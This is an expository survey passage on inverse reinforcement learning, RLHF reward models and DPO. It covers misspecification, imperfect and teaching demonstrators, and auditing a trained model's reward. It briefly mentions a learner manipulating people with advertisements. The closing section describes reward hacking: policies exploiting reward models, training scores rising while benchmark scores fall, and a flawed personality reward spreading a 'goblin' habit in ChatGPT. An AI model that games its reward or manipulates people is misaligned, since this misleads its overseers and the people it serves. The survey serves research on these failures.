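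The way an agent makes decisions can sometimes reveal its goal when its behaviour does not. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If we could read her decision procedure, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, in which case she seems to want the money. If she instead estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him to win. To do this with a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the chance of winning.

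A learner that can influence people might show them manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they like the products. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest describing manipulation as putting people in situations where their behaviour serves their own preferences badly, but this definition only helps if we already know those preferences.

### Which mistakes about the expert matter

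Most IRL methods fix in advance the rule that links the expert's cost to its behaviour, so it matters how much error in that rule they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and ask which costs a learner could infer if the expert follows one rule and the learner assumes another. Their strict standard requires the inferred cost to rank all policies in the same order as the true cost, while their looser standard requires only that both costs have the same optimal policies.

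A learner that assumes the expert is optimal fails both standards if the expert deviates from that assumption at all. The version analysed assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If a driver always takes the same one of two equally good roads, the learner would therefore wrongly infer that the other road is worse.

The likelihood used in Bayesian IRL, also called the Boltzmann-rational model, is much more robust to the expert's mistakes. A learner using it identifies the optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. Suppose three roads cost 1, 2 and 3, and a driver takes them on 50%, 10% and 40% of trips. The learner correctly infers that the first road is best, but wrongly infers that the third is better than the second. If roadworks closed the first road, it would choose the third, which is the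 worse of the two left.

The learner can be wrong about the amount of noise in the expert's choices and still rank all the policies correctly, because a wrong noise level only changes the scale of the costs. This is the only error it can make without risking the ranking. The same is true of maximum causal entropy IRL.

The discount factor and the transition probabilities have to be exactly right to meet either standard. The 2022 paper predicted that small errors in them would have small effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not always true. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 1 means that the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities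 are even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the learned reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

We can see how this happens in the two-state example. Suppose an optimal expert has a discount factor of 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. The following costs fit the expert's behaviour under the learner's assumption:

| Action | Inferred cost |
|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 |
| Switch to state 2 | −89 |
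| Stay in state 2 | 10 |
| Switch to state 1 | 99 |

These are the original costs shaped with a potential of 100 on state 2. With a discount factor of 0.89, staying in state 2 forever has a total cost of about 91, which is less than the cost of 99 for leaving. With the correct factor of 0.9, staying has a total cost of 100, so an agent that plans with these costs will leave and settle in state 1. If the learner's discount factor were wrong by 0.001, the same reversal would require a potential above 900.

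The theorem therefore depends on costs that consist almost entirely of shaping. If the learner knew that the cost depended only on the state, the error of 0.01 would make it overestimate the cost difference by about 1% under the maximum causal entropy model. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the restricted set contains the true reward. Their analysis is also worst-case, so a single counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee.

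Small errors in the observed policy can also have large effects. If the two-state expert chooses state 2 on 50.1% of steps but the learner estimates 49.9%, the learner will rank the two states in the wrong order. This would be the largest possible error under Skalse and Abate's distance, although the expert is almost indifferent between them and acting on the wrong cost would lose very little.

They conclude that researchers who use IRL to learn people's preferences should examine the results carefully. In their later work on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

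### Several imperfect experts, and experts who are still learning

Some methods allow for a poor expert without modelling the mistakes. Syed and Schapire's learner could improve on a bad driver because it was told which features were harmful, and Junca and Leiva let the expert's behaviour cost more than the optimum. Kim and colleagues combine several imperfect experts. The designer states how far from optimal each expert might be, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every expert is within its limit. If one driver always takes road A, another always takes road B, and each is at most 0.1 worse than the best road, then road C can be at most 0.1 better than either.

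Adding an expert can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it unchanged. If the experts together cover enough of the task, the set can come close to the one a perfect expert would give, even if none of them is nearly optimal.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one test, each expert knew about a different portal and ignored the rest. In the other, the first expert knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to an expert who knew them all. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour when both are scored by the inferred reward, so lower is better.

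| Experts | Number | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL gains almost nothing from the extra experts in the first test because it treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, and 19 of the 20 experts walk past any given portal. Kim and colleagues' method depends on the stated limits, which may exclude the true reward if they are too strict. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

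An expert may also improve during the recording. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. When there is only one state, one can simply predict that the person's latest choice is the best one. Acting on these predictions gives a total loss at most 1 more than the person's own.

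The reward itself can remain unknown, because once the person watches only thrillers, their choices give no new evidence about whether comedies are slightly worse or much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method's average error in the reward shrinks to zero, however long the observation lasts.

They get a better result for someone who learns the true rewards but keeps making random mistakes of the Boltzmann kind. Because the learner knows how the person makes these mistakes, the frequency of each choice indicates its value. The average error shrinks to zero if the learner knows the noise level and the sum of all the rewards.

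### A demonstrator who knows the learner is watching

People who know that a machine is learning from them may change what they do. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. In the apprenticeship version, the person demonstrates first and the robot then acts alone.

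If the person performs the task as well as possible, the robot's best response is to use IRL to work out which rewards are likely, and then RL to find the best policy for their average. But the person can often do better by acting differently.

In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

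Suppose $\theta=0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then infers only that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

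More generally, making two staples gives a total value of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above $41/92$ and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below $51/92$. The person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between these values, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly one half. Teaching helps most when the decision is close and the robot would otherwise misunderstand it. The range covers about 11% of the possible values of $\theta$, and the gain averaged over all values is only about 0.4%.

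Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid where the reward depended on the distance to 3 or 10 fixed points. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the task, and the robot then started from a random cell and acted alone. The robot used maximum entropy IRL. One kind of demonstrator maximised the reward along its own path $\tau$. The other chose the path that maximised

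$$w\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\|\mu_w-\phi(\tau)\|_2^2,$$

where $w$ contains the true reward weights, $\phi(\tau)$ the path's feature totals, and $\mu_w$ the feature expectations that the robot would associate with those weights. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up in order to teach.

In the illustrated example, the first demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Over 500 random sets of weights, teaching reduced the reward the robot lost, the error in its estimated weights and the error in the behaviour it predicted. The differences were highly significant ($F>962$, $p<0.0001$), though these statistics do not measure their size. The teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, an advantage that real people lack.

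Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the teacher's behaviour as moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it models the behaviour as random. If it models the behaviour as perfect, many different rewards would predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show it which one is correct.

A robot could go further and assume that the person is teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game. In their solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching, so the robot achieves more.

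This assumption is risky with real people. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with even odds. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere takes the pavement half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. After seeing someone take the pavement, the robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third if it assumes the person is just walking somewhere, but at zero if it assumes they are teaching.

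Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that one of the two possible misunderstandings is never worse than the other. Let $H_0$ be a person who performs the task and $H_1$ one who teaches. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be robots that give the best response to $H_0$ and $H_1$. If $U$ is the shared payoff, then

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle one holds because teaching $R_0$ works at least as well as performing for it. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes the person is only performing.

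Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path, and earned a bonus based on how well that learner did. The robot that assumed people were teaching did worse with those who were not, as the proof predicts. It was also slightly less accurate with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts the robot that assumes teaching, which is the more demanding assumption. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not solve the problem.

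### The cost as a classifier

On Arbital, Paul Christiano interprets the weights in the 2004 method as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner, which requires no theory of what the expert wants. He thinks it is also reasonable to call the classifier a reward function, as Abbeel and Ng do, because it should come to reward "successful human-like performance". The person who misunderstands the buttons is not a problem for this interpretation. The classifier detects that the person spends more time in state 1 than the learner does, and the learner corrects the difference.

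Christiano also wants the demonstrator to adapt, but not for the same reason as the teacher does in cooperative IRL. If a player stops collecting stars because the learner cannot copy this, the player is on the learner's side in a game against the classifier. If the classifier can predict their play, it can move first, and the player can study it before giving a demonstration.

A demonstration that the classifier cannot distinguish from the learner's play may be hard to find if people and machines move very differently. Christiano suggests the person could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X". Researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks their systems can imitate.

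Christiano argues that imitation need not limit the learner to human performance, because the people giving the demonstrations can use AI systems themselves, but considers it an open question how far this can go. Christiano thinks the main difficulty is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

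## Reward models followed by reinforcement learning in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots such as ChatGPT, infers a reward from people's comparisons of the model's responses and then optimises a policy for that reward. Many people who could not write a good summary of a technical report can still tell which of two summaries is better. Abbeel and Ng's method also infers a reward and optimises a policy for it, but it learns from demonstrations and revises the reward after each new policy, whereas RLHF developers often fit the reward only once. Researchers in this area use rewards rather than costs, so a higher number is better.

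Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. The learner knows the transitions exactly and can practise as much as the available computing power allows. Only the reward is unknown, as in the classical IRL setting.

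### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A typical RLHF process has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on good responses written by people. This is behavioural cloning, and it produces a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which gives a score to response $y$ to prompt $x$. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
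4. Use RL to raise the policy's average score, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which assumes that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Maximum entropy IRL treated the commuter's choice between two routes in the same way.

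Step 4 maximises the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\beta$ lets the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring responses.

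### What comparisons leave open

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the likelihood depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. When the reward applies to a whole response, this is the only form of potential shaping left. It is harmless in step 4, because $f(x)$ shifts the score of every response to a prompt equally and cancels in $Z(x)$. But it makes scores for different prompts incomparable, so a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily a better response than a medical answer that scores 2.

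Comparisons also greatly reduce the ambiguity about how to rank options the expert avoids. Abbeel and Ng's middle-lane driver never showed whether changing lanes was worse than leaving the road. With comparisons, a researcher can show people both and ask which is worse. The researcher can also estimate how much worse it is from how often people give each answer, provided that the assumed amount of noise is right.

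*ResponseRank* (2025) notes, however, that for a fixed set of items (here, responses), comparisons determine the scores up to a constant only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, as it was for the route the commuter took every day.

The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong about people. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of scores can reproduce the majority's choices. Raters may also choose without thinking carefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to $j$ as

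$$\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the reward, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention the rater pays and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default leaning. If 73% of raters choose the longer of two answers, its reward could be higher by 1. It could also be lower by 1, if raters have a default leaning of 2 towards long answers. Any reward at all can fit the comparisons with suitable defaults, so collecting more of them does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with demonstrations.

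Reward models trained on the same data can score the same response differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and had them score the same responses. The variance between their scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on each of four test sets. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry model, raising one response's score by 2 moves an even preference to 88%. Constant differences between the models' scores did not account for the variance.

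### Rewards from demonstration text

IRL from demonstrations also works with language models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) start from the usual training objective, which raises the probability of each token in the demonstration. They add a term that links the value of each token to the value of the text that follows, so the model learns from whole sequences and researchers can extract a reward from it.

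Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, stay closer to the 2004 approach. They describe each response by a small set of features and train a simple classifier on those features to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses. They use the classifier's score as the reward. This reward improved responses both when it was used only to choose the best of several candidates and when it was used to train the model. It helped models whether or not they had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations.

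Other researchers use demonstrations to train models to reason in tasks where no program can check the answer. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's while the model learns to answer like the expert, similar to GAIL. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to keep a reusable reward. The same reward is used to train the model, rank candidate answers and locate the step where the reasoning went wrong.

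### Inferring a trained model's reward

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the expert, to find out what its training rewarded. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RL to train both models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. Their learned reward was a linear function of the model's internal representation of a text. They fitted it to score non-toxic outputs from the trained model higher than toxic outputs from the model before RL.

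To check the result, they trained new models on the recovered reward. The table shows the recovered reward's accuracy in classifying toxic text and the probability of toxic output at each stage.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Toxicity before RL | After RL on the true reward | After RL on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 84.2% | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million | 88.5% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

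The smaller model provides the better evidence, because even training on the true reward hardly changed the larger one. The test was also easier than a real audit, because Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the hidden reward concerned toxicity and sorted the training examples accordingly. The learner's task was therefore close to ordinary toxicity classification. When the 70-million-parameter expert was badly trained, the recovered reward was right only 50% of the time, and training on that reward raised toxicity to 16.5%.

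Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the training process. Eight of these models classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it reflects the range of human preferences. But all 60 models came from the same training process, so their differences are weak evidence of how people differ.

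In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a distribution over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. They treat each response as a single action and, in each pair of outputs, count the trained model's response as preferred to the original model's. They then update the distribution over five rounds of data. On a model with 1 billion parameters, five rounds gave a much narrower distribution than one round, with similar accuracy.

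A narrow distribution is reassuring only if the model's assumptions are right. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in fixed features, so their distribution leaves out uncertainty about anything those features miss. They also approximate the distribution by treating the weights as independent, which tends to understate the uncertainty. When the hidden reward was helpfulness instead of toxicity, the recovered reward was higher for the trained model's response in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

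In theory, the ambiguity should be small. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If training reached the best policy and we know the model before and after, the log-ratio of their probabilities gives the reward up to the scale $\beta$ and a term for each prompt. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses this relationship to train a reward network that picks out the trained model's response from several by the original model. But real training stops before the optimum, and samples cover only a tiny share of possible texts, so the log-ratio describes how training changed the model, which may differ from what the reward favoured.

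### Whether the reward model is worth having

The same formula makes it possible to skip the reward model. If we substitute it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, $Z(x)$ cancels and only the policy is left:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

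Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in this way, with no RL.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, can give the same policy as learning a reward model and then running RL. This holds if the optimisation is exact and the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the policies. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 73% of the time, the reference policy gives both equal probability, and $\beta=1$. The reward model learns to score the first response about 1 higher than the second, and RL then trains the policy to produce the first response 73% of the time. DPO trains the policy to the same 73% without the separate reward model. The reward model cannot add information about people's preferences,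 because it is trained on the same comparisons as DPO.

Yet two stages usually work better in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarising online posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both methods. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the two-stage version won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whatever share of the comparisons they used. It even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

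They found evidence against several explanations:

- Extra training does not account for the gap, because a second pass of ordinary DPO did not close it.
- More machine-labelled data does not seem to make the optimisation easier, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped.
- More varied comparisons do not seem to be what makes reward models useful. When all the responses came from one policy, the two-stage version only roughly matched DPO from the same starting model, but it still improved a policy that DPO had already trained.

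One proposed explanation for why RL with a learned reward can do better than DPO is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a simple reward takes less data to learn, and RL then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search among all policies. This resembles the older argument for IRL over behavioural cloning, that a task's cost may be much simpler than the policy that minimises it.

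If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the two-stage version gained about 1 percentage point at most. It gained nothing when they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A model would need to know the reference summary to judge by that standard, and it could then write out that summary itself.

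Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the best reply. A DPO policy is also a reward model, since its log-ratio scores responses, but these scores tend to be less accurate than a separate reward model's. Razin and colleagues prove that the policy can learn to score responses correctly without learning to write good ones, so the difficulty of writing them does not explain the lower accuracy. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy's probability of producing a correct response need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$, a policy that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer can reach this margin while that chance stays below three in a billion.

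They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained with DPO, judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never produced a correct route itself. A separate reward model judged 98.0% of the pairs correctly.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to DPO's greater dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for sentences that mean the same thing, whereas DPO adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens. In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the responses. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style models were right only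 about 2% of the time. But the DPO-style models did as well or better when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics.

This reply does not fully refute Swamy and colleagues' argument. The theorem shows that a policy can judge well without writing well, but not that training will find such a policy from limited data. But a reliance on wording could also explain why the advantage disappeared in both special tasks, because two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase and ROUGE-L rewards exact words. An experiment that varied the difficulty of judging but kept the importance of wording fixed would help separate the two explanations.

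Either way, the advantage seems to come from how networks learn from limited data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for rewards that depend on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model designed to use few features has an error of about $k\log d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, DPO would need roughly 100 times as much data, ignoring constants. The paper also finds that two stages are at least as good as DPO when the policy network is too limited, but that DPO can be better when the reward model is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO becomes unreliable if no policy the network can represent corresponds to the true reward, and proposes a one-stage correction.

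The advantage of a separate reward model may also depend on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a language model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. If a reward model helps only when judging an answer is easier than writing one, it should help little with such questions.

### Optimising too hard

People's comparisons constrain a reward model mainly on text similar to the responses they saw. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring text, including text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, a policy that exploits a provisional cost does little harm, because the next round compares it with the expert and changes the weights. A fixed reward model is not corrected this way, so only the penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits the exploitation.

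Bou and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on a reward from the first of their five rounds, when many different rewards still fitted the data. The model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and stopping abruptly. When trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the decline over time, using rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, rather than comparisons. A model trained on medical questions was also scored on a medical benchmark that was not used in training. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2%. The training score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. By step 600, the benchmark score had fallen below its peak. On science questions,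 the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same decline occurs with DPO and when a reward model is used only to pick the best of many responses. Collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model restores part of Abbeel and Ng's loop and slows the decline, but each repetition helps less than the last.

A small error in a reward can also spread. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced them to a reward for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Further training then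 spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.
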